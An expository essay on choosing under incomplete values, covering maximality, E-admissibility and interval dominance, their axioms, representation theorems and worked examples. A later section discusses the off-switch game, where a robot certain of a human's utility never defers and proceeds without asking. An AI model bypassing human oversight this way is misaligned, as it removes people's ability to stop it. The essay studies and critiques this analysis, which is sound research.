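# Choosing with a Set of Utility Functions: Maximality, E-admissibility and Interval Dominance

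## Incomplete values and the idea of a permitted set

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. An agent with a single utility function can always choose by taking the option with the highest number, or either option if two tie. But many agents have incomplete values, which leave some options unranked. A person comparing a career as a violinist with one as a surgeon, for example, may find neither better without finding them equally good. We can describe such an agent with a set of utility functions, containing every one consistent with its values. Often no option is best under all of them, so the agent needs a rule for which options it may take. Three such rules, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, come from statistics and the philosophy of probability, where they are used for agents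 whose beliefs are incomplete.

### Lotteries and the completeness axiom

A lottery is an option that yields other options with stated probabilities. A train ticket that gets its holder to a meeting on time with probability 0.9 and late with probability 0.1 is a lottery in this sense. If a lottery p yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility under a utility function u is the probability-weighted average

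u(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit. For example, u and 2u + 3 rank all lotteries the same way.

*Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) states three axioms of this kind for actions with uncertain results, and the axioms for lotteries have the same form. Independence requires that if a is better than b, then a mixture of a with a third option c is better than the same mixture of b with c. Continuity requires that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then some mixture of a and c is better than b and another is worse. Completeness, which here includes a transitivity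 condition, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.

Completeness requires an agent's preferences to exist, while independence and continuity restrict how those preferences fit together. The game theorist Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962. Kikuti and colleagues note that an agent might lack a complete ranking because it only partly understands the situation, wants to leave out some of the detail of a complicated problem, or relies on experts who disagree. The language in which people state their preferences can also leave gaps. A CP-net, for instance, is a diagram of preferences about features of outcomes, such as "red wine rather than white, if the main course is meat". A few such statements may rank all possible dinners, but they generally leave some pairs unranked. The missing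 information is about utilities, since it is known which dinner each choice leads to.

### A set of utilities

An agent's values leave open a set U of utility functions. The agent counts x as better than y only when x dominates y, meaning that every utility function in U gives x a strictly higher value than y. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, a set of utility functions can represent them, given a technical condition on the set of prizes.

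Because the definition requires x to be strictly better than y under every utility in U, a single tie blocks domination. If x and y have the same value under one utility and x has the higher value under all the others, x does not dominate y, though one could reasonably call it better. A drawback of this convention is that not every incomplete preference fits it. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identified which preferences over lotteries have a compact set of utilities that preserves both indifferences and strict preferences.

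An example with two utilities is enough to show most of what can happen. A hospital manager has money for one new programme, and her values leave two utilities open: u₁, which attends only to how many patients the hospital treats, and u₂, which attends only to how well it treats each one. She can choose between three programmes. The numbers in each pair are the value under u₁ and the value under u₂:

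- f = (1, 0), a mass screening programme
- g = (0, 1), a small specialist ward
- h = (0.4, 0.4), a clinic that does some of both

The screening programme is better under u₁ and the ward is better under u₂, so neither f nor g dominates the other. The manager's values do not rank the two options, which makes them incomparable. This is different from indifference. She would be indifferent between them if f had the same value as g under u₁ and also under u₂.

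A small improvement to f shows the difference between incomparability and indifference. Let f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1) be the screening programme with slightly better equipment. If the manager were indifferent between f and g, any improvement to f would make it better than g. But f⁺ isn't better than g, because u₂ gives f⁺ only 0.1 and gives g 1. So f⁺ is incomparable with g, and g is incomparable with f, yet f⁺ dominates f. As Kikuti and colleagues note, incomparability may fail to be transitive. An agent that treated incomparable options as equally good would have to hold f⁺ equal to g and g equal to f, and therefore f⁺ equal to f, even though f⁺ has better equipment.

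The formalism can easily obscure this distinction. Economists and decision theorists commonly define indifference as the absence of a strict preference in either direction, as Kikuti and colleagues do when they set out the axioms. This definition is harmless when preferences are complete. When they are incomplete, it covers both ties and pairs of options that the agent has not ranked, without distinguishing between them.

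### Menus and choice functions

A menu is the set of options available in one choice, here {f, g, h}. A choice function maps each menu to a subset of that menu. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, describes it as "a function that chooses". Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, also require the subset to be non-empty. This requirement makes sense for an agent that has to act, because doing nothing, if possible, is itself an option on the menu.

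When the subset contains a single option, the agent chooses it. When it contains several, De Bock distinguishes two readings. The function may have chosen all of them, as a shopper might set aside three equally good apples, or it may have rejected everything outside the subset and have no grounds to decide between the options that remain. Both De Bock and Decadt and colleagues intend the second reading, which is the one that suits incomplete values. "Permitted" is a good word for the remaining options because it means only that the rule has not rejected them. The literature also calls them "admissible" or "optimal", but "optimal" suggests a merit that a permitted option need not have.

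A choice function can permit several programmes, but the manager can fund only one. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who named E-admissibility, treated it as the first of several tests. Later tests, such as an option's security (roughly, how badly it can turn out), select among the options that remain. Another approach is to rank all the options without first finding a permitted set. The best-known rule of this kind is Γ-maximin, which scores each option by its lowest expected value over the set of utility functions and chooses the option with the highest score.

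Γ-maximin produces a complete ranking of the options, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this ranking violates independence. An agent that gave up completeness because it lacked certain preferences would acquire those preferences by also giving up independence, an axiom it had no objection to. Γ-maximin also responds oddly to ignorance. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, observes that maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit fewer options as the agent's beliefs become more definite, whereas Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing. Similarly, Γ-maximin would give a confident recommendation to an agent with almost no settled values, and one may doubt that this confidence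 is justified. When the set has only one member, all four rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

### Where the rules come from

The three rules grew out of a dispute about belief. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, so a person can reasonably decline to call either of two propositions more likely. Later writers formalized this idea by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. If a forecaster can defend only the claim that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, her credal set contains every distribution that gives rain a probability in that range.

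The statistician I. J. Good thought that most subjective probabilities can be specified only to within an interval. Troffaes cites a 1952 paper by Good, along with Levi's later work, for E-admissibility (the "E" stands for expectation). This rule permits an option if at least one distribution in the credal set gives it the highest expected utility on the menu. Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, find a precursor to the rule in Leonard Savage's discussion of how a group should make a decision.

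Maximality compares options in pairs and permits an option unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution. Peter Walley set it out in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the book that did most to make "imprecise probability" the name of the field. It is also called "Walley–Sen maximality", for example in *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017), after Walley and the economist Amartya Sen, who studied the choice of undominated options from incomplete rankings. Interval dominance rejects an option only when its highest possible expected utility is below the lowest possible expected utility of some other option. Troffaes refers to a 2003 paper by Marco Zaffalon and two co-authors, on diagnosing dementia from incomplete test data, for a discussion of this rule.

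As Good is usually read, he and Levi differed over what a set of distributions represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief describes the "black box" model associated with Good, in which a person has one exact probability function but only indirect and imperfect access to it, though the appendix expresses doubt that Good held quite this view. For Levi, a person could refuse to name a number because she had clearly judged that the evidence warrants none.

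The same two interpretations apply to values. The manager may have a definite utility function that she has not yet discovered, in which case one of the options her rule permits may be a mistake by her own standards. Or her values may really not rank the screening programme against the ward, in which case there is no ranking for her to get wrong. The rules are mathematically identical in both cases, but a permission means something different to her in each, so an argument that is persuasive under one interpretation may be unpersuasive under the other.

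### Why the rules carry over to values

The literature on the three rules mostly holds utility fixed. Schervish and colleagues assume that the decision maker's values are determinate, and Troffaes measures all gains on one fixed scale. Kikuti and colleagues assume one precise utility function, though they note that other theories allow several. So we need an argument that rules built for sets of probabilities also make sense for sets of utilities.

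Suppose an action a leads to outcome a(ω) if the world is in state ω. For a probability distribution p and a utility function u, the expected utility of a is

V(a) = Σ p(ω) · u(a(ω)),

where the sum runs over all states. Each term is a probability times a utility. Hold u fixed and the expression is linear in p; hold p fixed and it is linear in u. Now let p range over a credal set, with u fixed. Each p yields one valuation, that is, one assignment of numbers to all the options. Let u range over U instead, with p fixed, and each u yields a valuation too. In both cases the agent ends up with a set of valuations, and a set of valuations is all that the three rules need as input.

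Linearity also makes the two sets behave alike under mixing. For any valuation, the value of a lottery between two options is the weighted average of their values, so a fair coin flip between f and g is worth (0.5, 0.5). Averaging two members of the set likewise averages their valuations. A mix of the manager's utilities with weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂ gives f the value w, g the value 1 − w, and h the value 0.4 for every w.

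These numbers come from Schervish and colleagues, who introduced f, g and h as bets. f yields 1 unit of utility in the first of two states and nothing in the second, g does the reverse, and h yields 0.4 in either. If the first state has probability p, where p is between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected utilities of f, g and h are p, 1 − p and 0.4. Replacing p with the weight w gives the manager's problem, with the same numbers.

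A separate question is whether U should contain such mixes at all. A set that contains every weighted average of its members is convex, and Levi held that credal sets must be convex because an agent torn between two distributions should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict. He thought that conflicts between values should also be resolved by weighted averages of utilities, and appealed to a theorem of John Harsanyi's. According to the encyclopedia, Levi does little to discuss or justify the premises. Convexity is disputed even for beliefs. Schervish and colleagues fix a single utility function so that the convexity of the credal set is uncontroversial, which it no longer is when an agent has several utilities.

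The parallel fails in one respect, because different utility functions share no common unit, whereas a bettor with several probability distributions counts all her winnings in one currency. Multiplying u₂ by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but the specialist ward is then worth (0, 10) and the clinic (0.4, 4).

### Larger menus and AI systems

An AI system's objective, whether written by people or produced by training, is likely to capture only part of what people care about. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone starts to optimise it. Giving the system a set of utility functions instead of a single one looks like a natural precaution, since the designers can then leave open the questions they have not settled.

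In the terms of choice theory, such a system becomes more capable when its menu grows while its utilities stay the same. A manager with more power over the hospital could perhaps bring about an option worth (3, −5), which treats three times as many patients as the screening programme but treats them atrociously. An agent with only u₁ would take that option. An agent with both utilities has a reason for it and a reason against it, and a permissive rule might reject it because of u₂ or allow it because of u₁.

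## How incomplete preferences yield a set of utilities

The hospital manager's two utilities came from the two things she cares about. An observer usually has less information, perhaps only which lotteries an agent prefers to which others. The 2004 theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers this case and also establishes how far such preferences determine the set of utilities.

In 1962, Aumann showed that an incomplete preference satisfying suitable axioms has a utility function that gives p a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p to q. But that function also ranks every pair that the agent leaves unranked, so one cannot recover the preferences from it. A set of functions avoids this problem because its members can give opposite rankings to exactly the pairs that the agent does not rank.

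### The axioms and the theorem

The notation p ≿ q means that the agent considers the lottery p at least as good as the lottery q. The theorem replaces completeness with a weaker axiom and states independence and continuity in terms of ≿.

- Preorder: p ≿ p for every lottery p, and if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: if p ≿ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r for every lottery r and every α between 0 and 1.
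- Continuity: if the lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ at every step, then p ≿ q.

No axiom requires that p ≿ q or q ≿ p. The agent is indifferent between p and q when both hold, and p and q are incomparable when neither holds.

Suppose the axioms hold and the outcomes form a compact metric space. Then there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≿ q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U. The condition on outcomes is mild. Any finite set of outcomes meets it, and so does the set of all sums of money from zero to a million pounds.

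### Why it holds

With n outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities, and the difference p − q between two lotteries is a list of n numbers that add up to zero. The proof uses the set D of all positive multiples of differences p − q for which p ≿ q. It obtains utilities from hyperplanes that separate D from points outside it.

This only works if the agent's preference between p and q depends on nothing but p − q. So suppose the agent accepts the comparison when both sides contain the same lottery r:

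½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½r.

If ½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½r, then p ≿ q. By independence, we can mix both sides with p, giving p a weight of one third, to get ⅔p + ⅓r ≿ ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r. Mixing both sides with q instead gives ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r ≿ ⅔q + ⅓r. By transitivity, ⅔p + ⅓r ≿ ⅔q + ⅓r, so the share of r has fallen from a half to a third. Repeating the step with suitable weights reduces it to a fifth, then a ninth, and so on towards zero, so p ≿ q by continuity. The same argument works for any starting share of r below 1.

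D is a convex cone, meaning that multiplying a member by a positive number or adding two members gives another member. Adding corresponds to mixing two preferences, which independence and transitivity allow. Continuity makes D closed, so it contains its boundary.

If p ≿ q fails, the difference p − q lies outside D. By a standard result in geometry, a flat surface through the origin separates a closed convex cone from any point outside it. There is therefore a list u = (u₁, …, uₙ) for which the sum u₁d₁ + … + uₙdₙ is at least zero for every d in D and below zero for d = p − q. This list is a utility function because it assigns one number to each outcome, and for d = p − q the sum is the expected utility of p minus that of q. So u is consistent with all the agent's preferences but gives p a lower expected utility than q. Let U contain every list for which the sum is at least zero for every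 d in D. Then p ≿ q holds exactly when every u in U gives p at least as much expected utility as q. With infinitely many outcomes the plan is the same, but showing that D is closed takes more work.

### An example with three careers

A student might become a violinist, a surgeon or a clerk. She cannot say whether the violin is better than surgery, but she makes two statements. A certain career as a violinist is at least as good as an even chance of surgeon or clerk. And a certain career as a surgeon is at least as good as a one-in-four chance of violinist, with clerk otherwise. Listing the outcomes in the order violinist, surgeon, clerk, the two differences are

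(1, −½, −½) and (−¼, 1, −¾).

Suppose she has no preferences beyond those that the axioms derive from these two. A utility function that gives the careers the values v, s and c must then satisfy v ≥ ½s + ½c and s ≥ ¼v + ¾c. Setting c = 0 and v = 1 leaves a single unknown, the value of surgery, which has to lie between 0.25 and 2. (The only utilities that these two settings leave out are the constant ones, which value all three careers alike.)

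Her two statements settle comparisons that she never made. Let A be a 0.9 chance of violinist and otherwise clerk, and let B be a 0.4 chance of surgeon and otherwise clerk. A is worth 0.9 and B is worth at most 0.8, so she must prefer A. The difference (0.9, −0.4, −0.5) also lies in the cone, since it is 32/35 of her first difference plus 2/35 of her second. If B instead offered a 0.6 chance of surgeon, its value could be anything from 0.15 to 1.2, which is a range on both sides of 0.9, so she would have no preference. Because expected utility is linear in s, checking s = 0.25 and s = 2 is enough for any pair of lotteries.

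### What the preferences leave open

In their abstract, Dubra and colleagues call the set of utilities unique "in a well defined sense", meaning that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone. The cone consists of all sums of a set's members with non-negative weights, plus any constant, together with the limits of the resulting functions. So the preferences determine the cone, but not a unit, a zero point or a weight for any member.

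If we fix the student's utility for the violin at 1, her utility for surgery ranges from 0.25 to 2, and the midpoint, 1.125, makes surgery look slightly better. If we fix surgery at 1 instead, the violin ranges from 0.5 to 4, and the midpoint, 2.25, makes the violin look much better. Both sets represent the same preferences, so averaging over the utility set adds a weighting that her preferences do not contain. Interval dominance has a similar difficulty, because the two values it compares may come from different utilities, so someone has to choose a scale.

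Maximality and E-admissibility don't need a common scale, but their results depend on which members of the cone go into U. The full cone contains the constant functions, which rate all options equal. With a constant function in U, no option dominates another, and E-admissibility permits the entire menu because every option ties for best under that function. An analyst has to remove the constants before using either rule. The boundary of the cone causes a similar but smaller problem. When s = 2, the student's certain career as a violinist ties with the even chance of surgeon or clerk, so the violin career does not dominate the gamble, even though she prefers the violin career.

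We also can't tell from preferences between pairs whether U contains mixes of its members. The manager's two utilities, u₁ and u₂, yield the same pairwise preferences as the set of all their weighted mixes. Suppose the clinic were worth 0.6 under both. It would be best under neither u₁ nor u₂, but it would be best under an equal mix, which gives the screening programme and the ward 0.5 each. The clinic would therefore be E-admissible if U contained all the mixes, but not if U contained only u₁ and u₂.

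### When beliefs are incomplete too

The student knew the probabilities she faced, but people usually don't. Economists handle this with a framework from Francis Anscombe and Aumann, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state of the world. The separation argument still works for acts, but each functional it produces only assigns a number w(ω, x) to each combination of a state ω and an outcome x. We can read these numbers as a belief p and a utility u only if w(ω, x) equals p(ω)u(x) plus a constant that may depend on the state. This requires the functional to rank lotteries the same way in every state where w(ω, x) varies with x.

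Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 1995 that strict, incomplete preferences satisfying their basic axioms yield a set of expected utilities. With two more axioms about states, they obtained a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. The utilities in these pairs are almost independent of the state, but not always exactly so.

Even if the agent's preferences between outcomes are the same in every state, the functionals that represent them may not factor into a probability and a utility. Suppose one functional ranks red over blue when it rains and blue over red when it is sunny, and another does the opposite. Together they leave red and blue unranked in both kinds of weather, so the agent's preferences look independent of the weather, yet neither functional factors. The same problem arises in Duarte's *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum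 Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (2026), a generalisation that replaces lotteries with the effects of quantum measurements. Duarte imposes state independence on each utility separately and obtains a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a quantum state.

Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella (2012) found a fairly weak condition, a partial form of completeness, under which incompleteness has only one source. The agent has either one utility function and a set of probability distributions, or one distribution and a set of utilities. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni (2013) allowed both the distribution and the utility to vary. Their more general axioms yield a set of distribution-utility pairs, and a stronger version yields a set of distributions and a set of utilities, with every combination included.

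Pairing each probability with its own utility can lead to a different decision than allowing every combination of the two. Suppose a patient is considering an operation that causes her 1 unit of discomfort whether or not it succeeds. Her surgeon gives it a 0.9 chance of success and values success at 2. Her family doctor gives it a 0.3 chance and values success at 5. The expected benefits are 1.8 and 1.5, both above 1, so a set with just these two pairs favours the operation. A set with every combination would also pair the family doctor's probability with the surgeon's value, which gives 0.6, and the operation would no longer dominate doing nothing. If the patient is only pooling two advisers, she has little reason to add a view that neither holds. But if her doubts about the medicine are unrelated to her doubts about her own values, any of the probabilities could go with any of the values,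 and the set splits into a probability set and a utility set.

The average of two functionals that each factor into a belief and a utility generally does not factor this way, so a set of belief-utility pairs is not usually convex. This is one reason for the dispute over convexity.

### Learning the set from a person's choices

To find the set of utilities for an AI system, a designer could interview people as we interviewed the student, narrowing the set with each statement. Developers more often learn utilities from data. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) learn two utilities at once from records of menus and the options a person kept from each. In their demonstration, the options are points on a line and the person has two hidden utilities. Offered the points 2.8 and 6.8, she keeps only 6.8,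 which is better on both utilities. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because 6.8 is slightly better on one utility (9.47 against 9.1 for 5.2) and much worse on the other (3.05 against 8.88).

The method starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, for each hidden utility, and updates it on the choices. After 100 choices among 60 points, the estimates have the right shape, but only up to any increasing transformation. This is weaker than the uniqueness in the theorem because the menus contain no lotteries, so the choices don't show how strongly the person prefers one point to another. The demonstration also assumes that there are two utilities rather than inferring the number from the data.

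The person may keep both options. Most developers of language models do not allow this. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and use the responses to train a reward model, a program that predicts such judgements. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing a choice makes a perfectly rational person look error-prone.

The argument uses the off-switch game. A robot shares the human's utility but has to learn it. It proposes an act x to replace the status quo o. It can then carry out x, keep o, or defer to the human, who either allows x or switches the robot off and keeps o. If the human never errs, deferring always yields the better of x and o, so the robot loses nothing by deferring. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain which act is better, deferring risks the worse act for no gain, so it is never optimal. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned from 30 noisy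 comparisons and kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred.

Now suppose that the human has two utilities, u₁ and u₂, and somebody makes her choose between options that they rank differently. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she combines the utilities as wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂, and that the weight w varies a little each time. It follows a Beta distribution (a bell-like curve between 0 and 1) with mean t and a large strength s, where a larger s means less variation. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the advantage of x over y under each utility, and ū for the average utility tu₁ + (1 − t)u₂. Then the probability that she picks x is approximately

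Φ( (ū(x) − ū(y)) / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as a standard model of a person with one utility who makes random mistakes, except that the size of the "mistakes" depends on the pair. It grows when the two utilities pull in opposite directions.

Suppose t = 0.5 and s = 25, so that τ = 0.1, and the hospital manager chooses between the improved screening programme f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1) and the ward g = (0, 1). She picks f⁺ whenever w is above 0.45, which happens about 69% of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility would conclude that she prefers f⁺ and would mispredict about three in ten of her choices. Between f⁺ and the original f = (1, 0), she always picks f⁺, because it is better under every weighting. A robot that is certain of the average utility assigns 0.6 to f⁺ and 0.5 to g. It expects about 0.57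 from deferring to her, so it goes ahead with f⁺ without asking.

The lemma is sound, but the conclusion about supervision applies only to a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility. By the same paper's results, an uncertain robot may still defer to a person who seems to make mistakes, depending on how unsure it is and how noisy she appears. So forced comparisons weaken the case for deferring but don't remove it, and Benavoli and colleagues go further than the game supports when they call the current procedure "flawed from the start".

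To fix this, they let the human report that two options are incomparable, and they give the robot a vector of payoffs, one for each utility. They prove that for a rational human, no alternative then dominates deferring. But this makes deferring permitted, not required. If the robot proposes f, worth (1, 0), and the status quo g is worth (0, 1), the human does not prefer f and would keep g. Deferring is therefore worth (0, 1) and going ahead is worth (1, 0). Neither dominates, so going ahead is permitted too. The paper states that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, but that is an extra rule, and all the safety in this case comes from it.

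The part about humans who make mistakes also contains a slip. The paper claims that if the robot has no uncertainty, some other option always dominates deferring, and it presents maximality and E-admissibility side by side as if this held for both. With conflicting utilities, a noisy human's response is worth a mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1), say (0.5, 0.5), and neither pure option beats that under both utilities. So maximality still permits deferring, although E-admissibility with just u₁ and u₂ rules it out, because under each utility one of the pure options is better.

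### Recognising a hard choice

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents with several objectives cannot tell when two options are incommensurable (Wang's word for incomparable). These agents handle their objectives in one of two ways. Scalarised optimisation adds the objectives up with fixed weights, as the planning software of a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress. Each option gets a single number, so any two options are ranked as better, worse or equal. Pareto optimisation keeps every option that no other option matches or beats on all objectives. But if cake counts as an objective, this method could keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though nobody finds the choice between them hard.

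Pareto optimisation uses a set with a utility function for every exchange rate between objectives, while scalarised optimisation uses a single utility function. People usually accept a range of exchange rates but not all of them, as the student did when she put surgery at between a quarter and twice the value of the violin.

Wang's proposed remedy, which occupies this middle ground, is an ensemble of reward models that put slightly different weights on the objectives. If every model scores the same option higher, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. Wang draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

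Transplant medicine, which Wang also discusses, provides an example. One possible rule for allocating livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 miles away, and another has an urgency of 25 and is 100 miles away. If the penalty is k points per hundred miles, the distant patient comes first when k is below 2.5. Models with penalties from 1 to 2 all rank the distant patient first. Models with penalties from 2 to 3 give conflicting rankings, and they still do if the distant patient's urgency rises to 36, so the options are incommensurable, not equal. If it rises to 38, all these models rank the distant patient first.

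The ensemble is the expected multi-utility representation with a short list of utilities, and the theorem helps to show its merits. Wang writes that optimisers, by design, cannot find options incommensurable. This is true of a single optimiser, but an ensemble of optimisers can. Wang also expects an ensemble to be slow and expensive, but it need not be when comparing two options. The score is linear in the weights, so only the extreme weights matter, and two models would be enough in the liver example.

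The remedy has a defect that Wang does not mention. One complaint against Pareto optimisation is that it cannot distinguish incommensurable bundles from those between which a consumer is indifferent, such as three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges. An ensemble whose models add up apples and oranges with different relative weights cannot represent that indifference either. The bundles tie only if two apples are worth exactly three oranges, which cannot be true in every model, so the ensemble would classify the pair as a hard choice. To avoid this, the designer has to know which exchange rates are settled and hold them fixed across all the models.

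Somebody has to decide which weights are acceptable, for example that penalties from 2 to 3 are and 1.5 is not. Wang gives no procedure for deciding this and does not test whether the remedy is technically feasible. Wang also doubts that asking people would work. A person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have already preferred it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by deliberating. If "incommensurable" were added as a possible answer, respondents would need philosophical training to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty, and a small panel of experts would not be representative.

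This seems too pessimistic. A single answer of "neither" is ambiguous, but several together are less so. Benavoli and colleagues describe one alternative explanation, that a person has a single utility but fails to notice differences below some threshold. Suppose the manager prefers f⁺ to f, and prefers a further improvement, f⁺⁺ = (1.2, 0.2), to f⁺. If she had one utility and a threshold, f⁺⁺ would have to be more than two thresholds better than f. So if she could not tell f from g, she would notice that f⁺⁺ is better than g. With two utilities, she still would not rank f⁺⁺ and g. A survey could separate these cases using ordinary comparisons that allow "neither" as an answer. It could not separate unsettled values from values that the manager has yet to discover, a distinction Wang insists on.

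The agent must still act after the ensemble identifies a hard choice. Wang considers handing the choice to a human, picking at random, and letting the agent revise its own objectives until it has a preference. A car in traffic cannot hand every hard choice to a human, and an agent might revise its objectives badly.

When the models disagree about a menu of two options, both options remain candidates. A larger menu is less straightforward. On the manager's original menu, a model with u₁ ranks the screening programme first and a model with u₂ ranks the ward first. Neither ranks the clinic first, but the clinic is worth 0.4 under both, and neither the screening programme nor the ward dominates it. The ensemble's disagreement shows that the choice is hard, but the designer still has to decide whether the agent may choose the clinic.

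## Maximality: rejecting only what a single alternative beats

Maximality allows the manager to choose the clinic, because no single option on the menu dominates it. For a menu A and a utility set U, the permitted options are

M(A) = {x in A : no y in A has u(y) > u(x) for every u in U}.

Maximality permits x if, for each rival y, at least one utility in U gives x a value at least as high as y's. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) define the rule this way in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. The utility can change from rival to rival. The clinic, worth (0.4, 0.4), does better than the screening programme under u₂ and better than the ward under u₁, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility requires a single utility under which the clinic does at least as well as both. Bradley points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that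 the two definitions differ in little more than the order of "for every rival" and "for some member of the set".

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, states the rule for a set of permissible utility functions, so it doesn't have to be adapted from a rule about beliefs. He names Hans Herzberger and Sen among its supporters. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Aumann considered the rule in the 1960s, long before Walley's book.

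### Ties

Suppose the ward could take some routine cases without lowering its standard of care, so that the manager can choose between g = (0, 1) and g′ = (0.5, 1). Option g′ is better under u₁, but the two tie under u₂, so g′ does not strictly dominate g and maximality permits both.

Weak dominance, also called Pareto dominance, requires only that y do at least as well as x under every utility and better under at least one. A rule based on weak dominance rejects g. Bradley thinks being weakly dominated is enough to make an option unworthy of choice, and it's hard to disagree in this case, since nothing in the manager's values favours g.

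Walley's version lies between these two. In Troffaes's formulation, the agent first discards every option that another weakly dominates state by state, regardless of the credal set, and then applies strict dominance over the credal set to the rest. Walley makes both comparisons in one step, which Troffaes shows gives the same result under a compactness condition that every finite menu meets. The manager has two basic utilities in place of two states, so she first compares options on u₁ and u₂ themselves, whichever mixes of them U contains, and discards g in favour of g′.

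The weak version and Walley's version can still disagree. Suppose U contains only the mixes that give u₁ a weight between 0.5 and 0.75. The screening programme f = (1, 0) is then worth between 0.5 and 0.75, and the ward g is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. They tie when the weight is 0.5. So f weakly dominates g over U, and the weak version rejects the ward. Walley's version permits it, because the ward survives the first step by being better than f on u₂ and survives the second by tying with f at weight 0.5.

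All three versions can keep an option that only narrowly avoids rejection. Bradley describes a coin of unknown bias and two bets, one that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads and another that pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The bets tie if the coin always or never lands heads, and otherwise the first is better, so it weakly dominates the second. If the second bet also pays a penny whatever happens, it is better by a penny when the coin never lands heads, so every version of the rule permits it. Yet with a fair coin it is worth only about 1p, while the first bet is worth 50p. Bradley calls such bets "almost dominated" and regrets that the rule keeps them.

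### Comparing the pairs

With n options and m utilities, the agent writes the values in a table with n rows and m columns. For each ordered pair of options x and y, it looks for a column in which x does at least as well as y. If there is one, y does not dominate x. If there is none, y dominates x and the agent deletes x. It can also stop comparing other options with x, because y dominates everything that x dominates.

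With n options and m utility functions, there are n² − n ordered pairs of options, and each pair needs at most m comparisons, so checking them all takes at most m(n² − n) comparisons. For a thousand options and ten utility functions, that is just under ten million, which a computer can do in well under a second.

The table below gives pairwise comparisons of the manager's three programmes and the better-equipped screening programme f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1). Each cell lists the utilities under which the row option does at least as well as the column option.

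| | f | g | h | f⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = (1, 0) | – | u₁ | u₁ | none |
| g = (0, 1) | u₂ | – | u₂ | u₂ |
| h = (0.4, 0.4) | u₂ | u₁ | – | u₂ |
| f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1) | u₁, u₂ | u₁ | u₁ | – |

Without the last row and column, every cell contains a utility, so maximality permits f, g and h, as Schervish and colleagues found for their three bets. Once f⁺ is available, f has an empty cell, so maximality rejects f but still permits g and h.

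The rule can reject f and keep g because permitting both never meant that they were equally good. Bradley uses the same example with payoffs ten times as large, and compares a choice rule to a vegetarian who crosses out every dish with meat in it. (The manager may also swap f⁺ for g and then g for f if she meets these choices one at a time, so a careless series of trades could still leave her with f.)

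### Checking only the extreme utilities

A convex U has infinitely many members, but the table still needs only a few columns. Suppose U consists of all weighted mixes of u₁, …, uₘ. Under a mix with weights w₁, …, wₘ, the advantage of y over x is

w₁(u₁(y) − u₁(x)) + … + wₘ(uₘ(y) − uₘ(x)).

Because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the sum is positive if every bracket is positive, and y then beats x under every mix. If some bracket is zero or negative, y does not beat x under the corresponding uⱼ, which is a member of U. So y dominates x over the whole of U exactly when it does so under u₁, …, uₘ. A user of the rule therefore doesn't need to take a position in the dispute over convexity.

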